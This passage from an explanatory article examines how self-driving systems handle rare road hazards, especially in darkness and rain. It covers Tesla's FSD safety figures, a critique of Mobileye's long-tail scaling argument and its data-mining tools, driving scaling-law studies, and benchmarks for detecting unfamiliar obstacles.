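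One new feature, Bike Rack Mode, is for a rack fitted to the Tesla itself. In this mode, Tesla restricts what FSD does, so the car does not reverse and it pulls over near the destination.

Tesla says that the new encoder improved the "critical intervention rate" by a factor of 25. But *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) points out that the company has not defined a critical intervention or given a baseline. For earlier versions, Fortune (2025) cited data collected by drivers in which the average highway distance between critical interventions rose from 85 miles with v12.5 to 724 miles with v13.2. Neither figure measures how often the system failed to detect an object.

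### No miss rate for darkness or rain

Tesla does not appear to have published a perception miss rate for any lighting or weather condition. Its main safety figures are crash rates. In the 12 months covered by its October 2026 report for North America, it recorded about 6 million miles per major collision with FSD in use. It gives about 660,000 miles for the average US driver, and bases its claim that FSD is nine times safer than a human on that comparison. But Teslas driven manually with active safety features on travelled about 2 million miles per major collision, so FSD's figure is only about three times better than theirs.

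Nobody has independently audited these figures. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman called an earlier edition of the report, from November 2025, "not a serious safety analysis". Even accurate crash rates would not measure how often FSD misses an object, because an attentive driver can step in before a miss becomes a crash.

Tesla acknowledges another limitation in *Article 39*, its online collection of safety evidence for FSD. The company's fleet-wide studies compare crashes on different types of road, but they do not control for weather, wet roads, time of day or lighting. If drivers use FSD less often at night or in heavy rain, FSD will look safer than it would if they used it in all conditions.

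Tesla has released some results by weather from more than 230,000 structured tests in six European cities. According to EVwire, FSD passed 98.3% of the tests in clear weather, 98.9% in rain and 98.6% in fog. These pass rates do not measure how many objects the system missed. Rain does not improve a camera's view, so the slightly higher score in rain may be because those tests were easier or the car drove more slowly.

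## Mobileye's argument that more data is not enough, and its proposed remedy

Tesla's data engine depends on a network learning a rare situation once the fleet has supplied enough examples of it. Mobileye, an Israeli company that sells driver assistance and automated driving technology to carmakers, argues that the number of examples needed can be impossibly large. On 27 May 2026 it published two posts by its co-founder Amnon Shashua and the computer scientist Shai Shalev-Shwartz. *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) sets out the mathematics, and *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes a remedy. A third post from the same day, *Diagnosing the long tail* (Mobileye, 2026), presents the tools the company built for that remedy.

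### How a rare event gets lost in the noise

The argument uses a very small neural network with one hidden layer of units between input and output. It learns by stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to fit one example or a small batch at a time.

In the invented training data, 90% of the examples are of one common type with two equally correct answers, and each example includes only one of the two, chosen at random. These examples represent ordinary driving, where a driver could safely merge now or wait, but the recording shows only one choice. The other 10% are many different rare examples, each with a single correct answer.

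To learn a rare example, the network must adjust its weights in a particular direction. Suppose this example makes up a share p of the data and the network has processed T examples in total.

1. The rare example has appeared about pT times. Its answer is always the same, so every appearance pushes the network the same way, and the pushes add up to a signal of about pT.
2. Most of the other steps come from the common type. Its answers are random, so the pushes go one way as often as the other. They don't cancel exactly, just as T coin tosses rarely give equal numbers of heads and tails. The typical imbalance is about √T.
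3. These random pushes are spread over d dimensions, where d is the number of values in the network's input. Only about 1/√d of each push falls along the direction that matters for the rare example, so the noise in that direction is about √(T/d).
4. The ratio of signal to noise is pT divided by √(T/d), which equals p√(Td). The network can learn the example reliably only when this ratio reaches about 1, so T must reach about 1/(d·p²).

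Suppose d is 10,000 and the event appears in one example in a million. The network then needs about 100 million examples, of which 100 show the event. If the event is ten times rarer, the network needs 10 billion examples, of which 1,000 show the event. The rarer event takes longer to turn up, and the network also needs more examples of it because more noise builds up in the meantime.

### From one event to the whole tail

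Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua then add up all the rare events. They assume that the events' frequencies follow Zipf's law, which roughly describes how often words occur in a language. The i-th most common event has a probability proportional to 1/i^β. The closer β is to 1, the heavier the tail, meaning that the rarer events account for more of the total probability.

Suppose that the network has learned every event down to place i and fails on all the others. Its error rate ε is the combined probability of those others, which shrinks in proportion to 1/i^(β−1). To reach a given ε, the network must therefore learn events as rare as ε^(β/(β−1)). Putting that probability into the formula for T gives:

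T ≈ 1 / (d·ε^(2β/(β−1)))

With β = 1.25, the exponent 2β/(β−1) is 10, so the error falls only as T^(−0.1), where T is the amount of data. Cutting the error from 1% to 0.01% would take 100^10, or 10^20, times as much data. Under the classical rate that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use for comparison, where the error falls as 1/T, it would take only 100 times as much.

| β | Error falls as | Data needed for a hundredfold cut |
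|---|---|---|
| 2 | T^(−0.25) | 10^8 times as much |
| 1.5 | T^(−0.17) | 10^12 times as much |
| 1.25 | T^(−0.1) | 10^20 times as much |

The result depends heavily on β, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out that a β of 1.25 produces an exponent close to the one they attribute to large language models. The post does not measure β for driving, so 10^20 illustrates how bad the problem could be and is not an estimate for any real car.

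### Where the toy network differs from driving

The 10^20 comes partly from the heavy tail and partly from the noise. If a network could learn each rare event from one clear example, T would need to reach only about 1/p instead of 1/p². With β = 1.25, a hundredfold cut in error would then take 10^10 times the data, still a huge amount. A program that memorized its examples could achieve this on the invented data, because each rare example always looks the same and has the same answer. The larger figure therefore reflects the training method, not one of the "fundamental information-theoretic limits" that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe.

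The account of the noise also has a gap. In the ideal network constructed in the post's appendix, the units responsible for rare examples switch off whenever a common example appears. An example doesn't update units that are off, so common examples would stop disturbing the network once it got close to this solution. The noise could still delay the network before then, but the appendix doesn't include a calculation of how long. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that networks with many layers do even worse.

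The toy model also rules out transfer between rare events, because it allows their answers to be arbitrary. A real network that has learned to avoid a mattress on the road will probably do better with a sofa. There is some evidence of such transfer. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, report that with more training data, their models became able to handle new scenes and manoeuvres by combining what they had learned.

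Imitating drivers gives a network a noisy training signal because there are often several good ways to drive through a junction, whereas there is usually only one right answer to whether a pedestrian is standing in it. The argument therefore applies most directly to end-to-end networks that imitate drivers, and less to detectors trained on labelled objects. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua list object tracking and other perception tasks among the ways to give a network a clearer signal.

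The formula can be extended to darkness. If poor light leaves a rare object with only a fraction c of its usual contrast, each appearance affects the network by only that fraction of the usual amount, and the data required grows by a factor of at least 1/c². At a tenth of the usual contrast, the network needs at least 100 times as many examples. At zero contrast, no amount is enough. This is a rough extension of a toy model, but it illustrates how the effects of rarity and a weak signal multiply.

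### Checking the Chinchilla figure

To show that real systems learn this slowly, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua cite the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula for how language models improve with size and training data. They put its exponents below 0.1. The original paper has higher ones. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted this formula:

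loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. N is the number of adjustable values in the model, and D is the number of pieces of text, or tokens, in its training data. The constant 1.69 is the lowest possible loss, which is above zero because language itself is unpredictable. With an exponent of 0.28, cutting the data term a hundredfold takes 100^(1/0.28), or about ten million, times as much data, compared with Mobileye's hundred billion billion.

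An older study, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), did find exponents below 0.1, about 0.095 for data and 0.076 for model size, but it used a formula without a floor. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the two sets of exponents differ partly because the formulas do.

According to the Chinchilla formula, increasing the training data of a very large model from 1 billion to 10 billion tokens cuts the data term from 1.24 to 0.65. The total loss, which includes the floor, falls only from 2.93 to 2.34. Fitting that total without a floor would give an exponent of about 0.10, close to Kaplan's. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua write their law with separate terms for model size and data, as Hoffmann and colleagues did, but they leave out the floor and use the lower exponents. This exaggerates how much data is needed to reduce the part of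 the error that data can remove.

The Chinchilla exponent may be too low. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original results from a published graph and fitted the formula again. Their exponent for data was 0.366, which would reduce the requirement to about 300,000 times as much data. Hoffmann's team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early.

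Even if real exponents were near 0.1, that wouldn't confirm Mobileye's explanation for them. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes one popular suggestion, that they come from skewed frequencies in the data, such as Zipf's law. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) offers a different account, based on how quickly the links between words weaken with distance and how much each extra word of context helps prediction. It predicts an exponent of about 0.185 for a collection of Wikipedia text, and the results from trained models were consistent with that.

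### How driving models improve with data

Language models are only a stand-in for driving models, and researchers have begun to measure driving models directly. The largest study here is Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), which trained 84 models of different sizes on 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. The models predicted how the car and the road users around it would move over the next 11 seconds.

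The models' loss fell steadily as the team used more computing power on larger models and more data. The number of failed runs also fell in tests where versions of the models drove a simulated car. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver.

In both cases, a curve that levels off at a constant fitted the results better than one that falls towards zero. Baniodeh and colleagues don't know whether the constant reflects real unpredictability in traffic or flaws in the study, such as limited data and too little detail about the scene. They also found that the best driving model for a given amount of computing was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed much more data. They suggest one reason may be that most driving is uneventful, so a model needs more of it to encounter the less common kinds.

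These results support Mobileye's view that progress slows, but not its figure of 10^20. The study also didn't test perception. Its models received the positions and speeds of road users that other software had already detected, so it can't show whether more data would help a car detect a pedestrian in the dark.

Zheng and colleagues, at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto and several research institutes, did use raw camera and lidar data. They trained end-to-end models on between 10,000 and 4 million recorded demonstrations. As the training data grew, the average distance between a model's planned path and the human driver's fell as a power law with an exponent of 0.188, so doubling the data cuts that distance by about 12%.

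| Study | What it measures | Data exponent | Data needed for a hundredfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | Language, total loss | 0.095 | about 10^21 times |
| Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua | Toy network, β = 1.25 | 0.1 | 10^20 times |
| Zheng and colleagues | Driving, distance from human path | 0.188 | about 4 × 10^10 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Language, loss above the floor | 0.28 | about 10^7 times |
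| Besiroglu and colleagues | Language, loss above the floor | 0.366 | about 3 × 10^5 times |

The last column extends each trend far beyond the tested range, and the errors are of different kinds. A path 20 centimetres from the human driver's may be just as safe, so cutting path error a hundredfold does not mean cutting crashes a hundredfold. The exponent also depends on the model, not only on the road. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that larger models gained more from extra data once data was plentiful.

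Mobileye says that more than 8 million vehicles send it data every day. If each supplied a full hour of driving a day, they would need about 1,500 years to record ten million times as much as Waymo used. With the exponent from Besiroglu and colleagues, less data would be needed, and recording it would take about 45 years. Both are too long to wait, so correcting Mobileye's numbers does not change its practical conclusion.

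### Raising the share of rare examples

Zheng and colleagues also ran an experiment directly relevant to the remedy. In simulated drives, their models' safety scores rose quickly at first, but the gains slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. They suspected that the mix of data had begun to matter more than the amount. So they picked two scenario types, out of 23, on which a model trained on 2 million demonstrations did badly, and added examples of these two types while keeping the total at 2 million.

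Doubling the examples reduced the path error in those two scenarios by 9.7 to 16.9%, and quadrupling them reduced it by 22.8 to 32.9%. Based on the overall trend, quadrupling the entire dataset would cut the average error by about 23%. A few hundred or a few thousand well-chosen examples reduced the error in the two scenarios roughly as much as 6 million ordinary ones might have.

This is the best evidence here for targeted collection, but it covers only two scenario types. Judging by their names, both involve moving between main roads and side roads, which requires choosing the right path rather than recognizing an unfamiliar object. The experiment did not measure missed obstacles or isolate the effects of night and rain.

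### Scenario boosting and Meteor

Mobileye's remedy applies the same idea automatically. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua begin with a second objection to ordinary training, that it minimizes the average error. In their example, a fallen motorcyclist is lying in the road in one scene out of 100 million. Failing on every such scene adds almost nothing to a network's average error, so training does little to correct the failure, and it will recur whenever the scene does.

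An older technique called boosting increases the weight of the examples that a model gets wrong. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua see two problems with using it for driving. A single wrong label can mislead it, because the model will keep "failing" on that example, and the training data may not contain enough variations of a rare scene. Their version, scenario boosting, groups examples into scenarios that can be described in words. For each scenario it takes the average error over many variations, and then it trains the network to reduce the worst of those averages:

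minimize, over possible networks, the maximum, over scenarios, of the average error across variations

An isolated labelling mistake has little effect on such an average, whereas a real weakness shows up in variation after variation.

A tool called Meteor searches for the scenarios in a library of millions of hours of driving. A vision-language model, an AI system that handles both images and text, has described every clip in about 120 words, scored it for visibility and rarity, and recorded the weather and whether it was day, dusk or night.

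Meteor examines a failure and proposes a cause. In one of Mobileye's examples, the detector seemed to give a person a high enough score only when the head, torso and legs were all visible. Meteor then writes search queries such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood" and retrieves matching clips. If the detector does much worse on these clips than on average, Meteor keeps the explanation and adds more such clips to the training data. Otherwise, it treats the original failure as a one-off. Meteor is meant to automate this diagnosis, whereas Tesla's engineers had to notice the bicycle on the rack themselves.

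The formula from the toy network shows why this could help. Suppose a failure affects one example in a million, and retrieval raises the share of such examples in the training data to one in 1,000. Since T scales with 1/p², the network needs a million times fewer training steps to learn them. But the fleet still has to collect the examples, and finding 1,000 of them at one in a million requires recording a billion scenes.

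If fallen motorcyclists appear far more often in a network's training data than on the road, the network may also start detecting them where there are none. Mobileye's posts contain no miss rates or false positive rates from before and after retraining, so readers can't tell how well the method works or whether it has this side effect. The company also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since it sells systems developed with these tools.

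### Searching for scenes that are hard to see

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *nuReasoning*, give some idea of how well a vision-language model can find rare scenes. They used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to classify 30-second clips of front-camera video from the automated driving company Motional and rate their difficulty from 1 to 10. Human experts checked the clips that scored 5 or more and confirmed 81.72% of them as valid long-tail scenarios. Reviewers for Waymo's WOD-E2E kept only about 30% of the scenes their automatic search had selected, though they used different criteria.

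Of the selected clips, 81.72% were useful, but the experts checked only clips above the threshold, so we don't know how many useful clips the search missed. That number matters more for dark and wet scenes, because a pedestrian who is barely visible in the front-camera video may not appear in the model's description at all. Huang and colleagues also required that the unusual element had changed how the car drove, for instance by making it brake. This excludes harmless oddities, but it can also exclude hazards that neither the driver nor the software noticed.

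The search produced 20,000 clips of 20 seconds each, including some in a category for degraded perception. Models planned better paths when they were trained on explanations of the right decision as well as on the driving itself. The explanations mainly help correct wrong responses rather than missed detections.

Meteor has a limitation similar to that of Tesla's triggers. It begins with the model's failures on its training data, so it cannot start from an unlit pedestrian whom nobody labelled. Lidar-based labels could reveal some of these cases.

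### Generating night and rain

When the library has too few examples, Mobileye creates more with a generator called Genario. Genario produces photorealistic video of a scene, then varies the obstacle's position and shape, the road layout, and conditions such as darkness, rain, snow, glare and fog. Waymo and Nvidia have built related systems, usually called world models, that generate driving scenes.

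Generating scenes avoids the wait for rare events. It is particularly useful at night, when a person labelling a real image may not be able to tell whether a dark shape is a pedestrian. The developer of a generated scene knows where the pedestrian is because the software put it there.

Like any simulated data, generated video may get the physics wrong, even when it convinces a human viewer. If the generator leaves every pedestrian with a faint but visible outline, the detector learns to look for outlines that a real sensor would lose in noise. Errors in simulating a wet lens or the reflections of headlights on a flooded road could mislead the detector in the same way.

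A fair test would train two copies of a detector on the same real recordings, add generated night and rain scenes to the training data of only one, and compare their miss rates and false positive rates on real roads at night and in rain. A third copy, given the same number of additional real scenes, would show how much generated scenes help compared with real ones. Mobileye's posts include sample videos but no test of this kind. Koopman expects generated data to help with some combinations of familiar things, but he thinks it probably will not be enough.

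### Can anyone list the whole tail?

Mobileye and Koopman appear to disagree about whether the long tail of rare road events can ever be fully covered. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua write that the tail is huge but "enumerable once you have the right semantic tools", while Koopman considers it practically infinite.

Much of Koopman's argument concerns combinations of ordinary things. A person with a hand on a fixed stop sign may be waiting to cross, so the car should stop, let the person cross and then drive on. A construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole looks similar, but the car must stay where it is until the worker turns the sign round. Any decent training set includes people, poles and stop signs, but the right response depends on how they are combined. With just 200 such elements, there are about 1.3 million possible groups of three and 65 million groups of four. Most make no difference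 to how a car should drive, but nobody knows in advance which ones do.

Koopman has argued since a 2018 paper, *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling*, that rare events can keep a system from becoming safe enough. Suppose one fleet faces 10 kinds of hazard, each occurring once every 10 million miles, and another faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles. Both fleets meet a hazard once per million miles on average. After 100 million miles, the first has met every kind about 10 times, and its engineers can fix nearly all of them. The second has met about 100 different kinds, once each, and fixing all of those removes only 0.1% of its risk.

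Mobileye's own formula supports the same conclusion. With β = 1.25, a network that had learned the 10,000 most common rare events would still fail on about 9% of the tail. Reducing that to 1% would require learning about 57 million events, compared with about 60 if β were 2. If Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua are right that driving has a tail as heavy as the one in their main example, listing its events one by one is hopeless.

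They would answer that Meteor lists classes of failure, not single events. "Partly hidden pedestrian" covers people behind bins, bonnets and umbrellas, and a network that learns the class may handle all of them. The disagreement is then about how much of the risk such classes cover and how well training on some members of a class carries over to the rest. Both can be measured, for example by retraining on part of a class and testing on objects and places the network has never seen. Mobileye does not report such a measurement in these posts.

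In *Diagnosing the long tail*, Mobileye sets aside "black swan" events, combinations so unusual that developers can't realistically train for them. Koopman thinks the relevant question is whether developers can catch enough edge cases to make the remaining risk acceptable. He believes doing so is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all, and warns that retraining on a known problem sometimes fails, as Waymo found with school buses.

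Until then, he argues, robotaxis will need remote assistants, people who help the car with situations it can't resolve. But the car has to detect that it needs help, and Koopman notes that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in these situations. For example, if a car fails to detect a pedestrian on a dark road, nothing prompts it to request help.

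## Research benchmarks for objects a model has never seen

If nobody can list every rare event in advance, a perception model needs a way to flag objects that match nothing in its training data. Ordinary models can't do this, because they must assign every pixel to one of their known classes. They label a mattress on the road as "road", "car" or whichever class scores highest. In anomaly segmentation, a model also gives each pixel an anomaly score, and researchers have built public benchmarks to compare ways of calculating it.

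These benchmarks mostly test perception of unfamiliar objects rather than unfamiliar conditions. Few of the test images show night or rain, and a high score on images without them is weak evidence about perception in those conditions.

### How the tests developed

Most of the camera tests treat an object as unknown, or an anomaly, if it fits none of the 19 scored classes in Cityscapes, a widely used collection of street scenes. A car in an unusual colour does not count, because it still fits the car class.

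Lost and Found (2016) contains images of small obstacles on German streets. Its test set has 1,203 images, but these are closely spaced video frames from only 13 scenes, with nine types of object. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) points out that Lost and Found counts children and bicycles as anomalies even though Cityscapes contains both. Fishyscapes (2019) refines the labels on some Lost and Found images and adds new images made by pasting unfamiliar objects into Cityscapes scenes. Pasting adds variety with little effort, but the edges or lighting of a pasted object can reveal that it was added.

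SegmentMeIfYouCan has two tracks. The anomaly track has 100 photographs from the web, each of a different scene, with 26 types of object that can appear anywhere in the picture, such as animals, jet skis and carriages. The obstacle track has 327 images from Switzerland and Germany, with 31 types of object on the road itself, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. Chan and colleagues keep the correct labels secret so that developers can't tune their methods to them.

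CODA (2022) tests detectors that draw boxes instead of labelling pixels. It contains 1,500 real driving scenes with about four unusual objects in each.

Two newer tests use lidar data. AnoVox consists of camera and lidar data from road scenes in the CARLA simulator. Spotting the Unexpected, or STU, contains 72 real driving sequences recorded with a 128-beam lidar. Some of its anomalies occurred naturally in traffic, and researchers placed others, such as buckets, chairs and surfboards.

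### How to read the scores

The main score is average precision over pixels. A second score is the false positive rate among normal pixels when the alarm threshold is set low enough to catch 95% of the anomalous ones.

Both scores favour large objects. In the anomaly track, the largest object covers about 7,000 times as many pixels as the smallest, so a method can miss many small objects and still score well. Chan and colleagues therefore also count whole regions. The best method in their 2021 comparison had an average precision of 85.1% on the obstacle track. But when a hit had to overlap the real obstacle by more than half, the method missed 177 of the 388 obstacles. Some of those were obstacles it had found but outlined poorly, but it still missed 136 when the required overlap was lowered to a quarter.

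### What each method does with a mattress

The simplest method uses the model's own uncertainty. It calculates an anomaly score by subtracting the probability of the most likely class from 1. If the model gives a mattress on the road a 40% chance of being a car and a 35% chance of being road, the score is 0.6 and the mattress stands out. If the model gives "road" 98%, the score is 0.02 and the method misses the mattress. Such misses are common because models tend to be overconfident about objects they have never seen.

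Other versions run several slightly different copies of the model and measure how much their outputs differ, or measure how far the model's internal description of a pixel is from the typical one for the nearest class. On the obstacle track, methods of this kind had an average precision between 1.1% and 21.2%. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) still finds that simple confidence and distance scores perform poorly on both tracks.

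Reconstruction methods compare the photograph with an artificial copy. One network labels every pixel, and a second redraws the street from those labels alone. If the first network labels a mattress "road", the second draws asphalt there, and a third network flags the difference. A variant called road inpainting erases one patch of road at a time and fills it in from its surroundings, which replaces the mattress with plausible road. These methods can also flag a crack or a pile of leaves missing from the redrawn version.

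A third group of methods trains on example anomalies, known as outliers. In the method called maximized entropy, researchers retrain a Cityscapes model on its original images plus photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, choosing only photographs that show none of the Cityscapes classes. The training goal has two parts:

(1 − λ) × error on Cityscapes + λ × penalty for confidence on COCO objects

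The weight λ sets the balance between them. For a COCO object, the ideal output gives each of the 19 classes an equal probability of about 5%. The anomaly score is the entropy, −Σ p log p, which is highest when the probabilities are equal. COCO includes beds, so a mattress should be one of the easier cases.

The newest methods start from large vision models already trained on very large image collections. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) uses one called DINOv3, unchanged. DINOv3 turns each small patch of an image into a list of numbers that describes the patch's appearance. Additional networks, trained only on Cityscapes, estimate how probable those numbers are for each known class. A patch of mattress should be improbable for every known class.

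SAFe then uses SAM3, a model that outlines objects, to average the scores over each outlined shape, so the whole mattress gets one score. It also uses SAM3 to find "road", "sidewalk", "terrain", "vegetation" and "sky", and resets the anomaly score in those areas to the lowest value in the image. This removes false alarms from road markings, but it would also cause SAFe to miss a grey mattress that SAM3 mislabelled as road. On one validation set, the two SAM3 steps raised average precision from 60.4% to 81.3%, but the false positive rate at 95% detection also rose, from 2.5% to 11.0%. Missing some real objects in this way could produce that pattern, though Delić and colleagues do not test this explanation.

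### What example anomalies add

The table gives average precision on SegmentMeIfYouCan. The first six rows come from Chan and colleagues, and the last three from Delić and colleagues.

| Method | Example anomalies in training? | Anomaly track | Obstacle track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | No | 28.0% | 15.7% |
| Image reconstruction | No | 52.3% | 37.2% |
| Road inpainting | No | Not tested | 52.6% |
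| Void classifier | Yes | 36.8% | 9.2% |
| SynBoost | Yes | 56.4% | 70.3% |
| Maximized entropy | Yes | 85.5% | 85.1% |
| PixOOD (2024) | No | 68.9% | 88.9% |
| UEM (2025) | Yes | 95.6% | 94.4% |
| SAFe (2026) | No | 95.9% | 95.5% |

In 2021, the best method that used example anomalies beat the best one without them by about 33 percentage points on each track. Maximized entropy and highest class probability are the fairest pair to compare because both used the same type of network. Retraining on COCO objects and changing the score together raised the result from 28.0% to 85.5% on one track and from 15.7% to 85.1% on the other. The mIoU on ordinary Cityscapes classes fell only slightly, from 90.3% to 89.3%.

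The choice of training examples mattered. The void classifier was trained on regions that the Cityscapes labellers had left outside the 19 classes. It did worse on the obstacle track than the simple probability score, which used no such examples.

By 2026 the advantage of training on example anomalies had almost disappeared. Without using any, SAFe scored slightly higher than UEM on both tracks. However, *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares a different method that needs no retraining with several older methods and finds that the ones trained on outliers still perform best overall.

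SAFe also depends on a lot of data, though not on footage of rare road events. A simplified version tested on three validation sets had an average precision of 77.5% with DINOv3 and 51.9% with the better of two networks trained on ordinary labelled photographs. DINOv3's training images may well have included mattresses, even though nobody trained SAFe to treat them as anomalies. Training on a broad range of images seems to have replaced most of what the hand-picked examples once contributed.

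### Anomalies of a different kind

A developer who trains a model on debris also needs it to detect other kinds of objects. Chan and colleagues split the anomaly track by object type, which gives some indication of whether models can do this. Maximized entropy training used COCO images, which include many animals, so some of the training examples were fairly close to the animals in the test.

| Objects in the image | Images | Image reconstruction | Maximized entropy | Gain |
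|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 59 | 51.4% | 92.2% | 40.8 points |
| Unusual vehicles | 23 | 57.8% | 79.0% | 21.2 points |
| Other, such as cones and tents | 11 | 40.4% | 51.6% | 11.2 points |

The gain carried over to every group, but it was much smaller for the less familiar ones. The group with eleven images is too small for a precise estimate, though the advantage there remained large on the other score. To catch 95% of anomalous pixels in that group, maximized entropy had to flag 18.3% of normal pixels, compared with 55.1% for reconstruction.

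The ranking can reverse on a different dataset. Road inpainting used no example anomalies and scored more than 30 points lower than maximized entropy on the obstacle track, but on Lost and Found, with children and bicycles excluded, it scored 83.0% to maximized entropy's 77.9%. The streets in Lost and Found resemble those in Cityscapes, which probably helped the methods that had learned only what normal roads look like.

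Newer methods also score lower when the test changes. Delić and colleagues ran SAFe on ISSU, a larger collection of road scenes with its own training images. Trained on Cityscapes, SAFe scored 93.8% for obstacles on the road in ISSU's "static" images, but only 32.1% for anomalies anywhere in the scene, compared with 95.9% on the corresponding SegmentMeIfYouCan track.

Unfamiliar roads can cause as much trouble as unfamiliar objects. RbA, a 2023 method that looks for regions that fit no known class, scored 95.8% on the same ISSU obstacles when trained on ISSU's own roads but 76.1% when trained on Cityscapes. Its false positive rate at 95% detection rose from 1.7% to 68.9%. SAFe's rose only from 1.5% to 1.7%, which strongly supports using a large pretrained model.

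### Generated shapes for lidar

The clearest experiment on the choice of example anomalies uses lidar. In *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained versions of one model on different examples and tested them on STU's validation sequences.

One version was trained on real objects that the original labels left out, mainly rubbish bins, parking meters and lamps. Another was trained on artificial bumps, which need not look like any real object. To make a bump, the software picks a patch of road in a lidar scan, generates a smooth random pattern over it, and raises the points where the pattern is strongest. It then labels the largest connected lump "unknown".

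| Example anomalies | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Leftover real objects | 2.1% |
| Leftover objects and generated shapes, treated alike | 11.0% |
| Generated shapes only | 67.1% |
| Both, with leftover objects given less certain labels | 74.2% |

Real examples of the wrong kind barely helped, and adding them to the generated shapes at full weight made performance much worse. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model memorizing a few repetitive objects instead of learning a general boundary between known and unknown. A mattress isn't shaped like a parking meter, but it rises from the road surface as the generated bumps do. The experiment supports training on varied artificial anomalies much more than collecting every odd object that appears in the recordings.

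On the hidden test set, the full method scored 61.3%, compared with 5.2% for the previous best. But when results were counted by whole object, it found only 25.6% of the unfamiliar objects, slightly fewer than the 26.1% found by a simple confidence score that used no example anomalies.

On the hidden test, training on generated shapes greatly reduced false alarms but did not increase the number of objects found. Judging from the published object scores, about 40% of the objects reported by the new method were real, compared with about 1% for the confidence score. The validation results were better, with the detection rate rising from 26.6% to 50.5%.

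### Learning only from normal roads

*AD4AD* (Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues, 2026) tested eight methods that factories use to spot defective products. These methods train only on normal images and flag anything that deviates from them. The test used a version of AnoVox with 1,850 camera frames from 10 simulated scenes. About 15% of the frames contain anomalies.

Several methods were very good at deciding whether a frame contained an anomaly, but locating the anomaly within the frame was harder. PatchCore, which compares each image patch with stored normal ones, separated normal from anomalous frames almost perfectly, but its average precision for pixels was only 2% to 9%, depending on the network. CFA, which also compares patches with stored normal ones, had the highest pixel score, 68%. Tiny-Dinomaly, a compact model, scored 66% and took 19 milliseconds per image.

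An object's position matters for driving because a mattress can make a frame anomalous whether it is on the verge or in the lane, but the car needs to brake only if it is in the lane. Genilotti and colleagues also found that methods tended to miss very small or distant objects and could produce wrong anomaly maps on bends. Ten simulated scenes are a narrow basis for judging performance on real roads, and the paper gives no results for night or rain.

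The highest scores in these papers are:

| Test | Average precision | Method | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly track | 96.3% | UNO | 2024 method, in a September 2026 comparison |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacle track | 95.5% | SAFe | September 2026 |
| AnoVox, camera pixels | 68% | CFA | April 2026 |
| STU, hidden test | 61.3% | Li and colleagues' method | April 2026 |

The figures come from different kinds of data, so the table doesn't rank the methods. The scoring rule also affects the results, even on familiar images. On OoDIS, which adds labels for individual objects to the SegmentMeIfYouCan images, SAFe scores 66.7% for road obstacles when a detection needs 50% overlap with the labeled object to count.

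### Night, rain and snow

SegmentMeIfYouCan's obstacle track has 85 extra images taken at night and in extreme weather such as snowstorms. Chan and colleagues left these images out of their experiments because they differed too much from the models' training data. That is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of unfamiliar objects, but the published obstacle scores therefore do not cover performance at night or in extreme weather.

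The 327 scored images come from seven kinds of road scene, none at night. Two of the seven, dark asphalt after rain and a wet road reflecting the sun, have wet surfaces and account for 119 images. Chan and colleagues found that no method performed consistently across the seven. They warn that a model may mistake a wet or gravel surface for an anomaly simply because it looks different from the roads in the training data.

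A separate dataset of small obstacles in India gives a rough idea of how methods perform when the camera image is poor. Its designers intended it for systems that combine cameras with lidar, so they deliberately made the camera images difficult, with low light, blur and barely visible objects. Maximized entropy, which had scored 85.1% on the obstacle track, scored 4.9%. SynBoost, the best method by average precision, scored 12.5% and missed 1,009 of 1,203 obstacles, even with the overlap threshold set at 25%.

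The obstacles were also tiny, so darkness alone did not cause this collapse. But Chan and colleagues conclude that the cameras captured the obstacles poorly, which is the weak-signal problem rather than a shortage of examples.

Other tests have included bad weather but have not settled the question. BDD-Anomaly has 810 images, some taken at night or in rain or snow, but its "unknown" objects are motorcycles, bicycles and trains, all of which are Cityscapes classes. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) introduces ComsAmy, which its creators describe as the first benchmark to combine varied weather, complex driving scenes and a broad range of anomalies. Delić and colleagues do not include ComsAmy among SAFe's four benchmarks, and they do not break down their results by light or weather. SAFe's scores, the best at present, therefore can't show how well it would find a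 mattress on a dark, wet road. Researchers have tested the recognition of ordinary objects in such conditions far more thoroughly.

### From false positives to false alarms per hour

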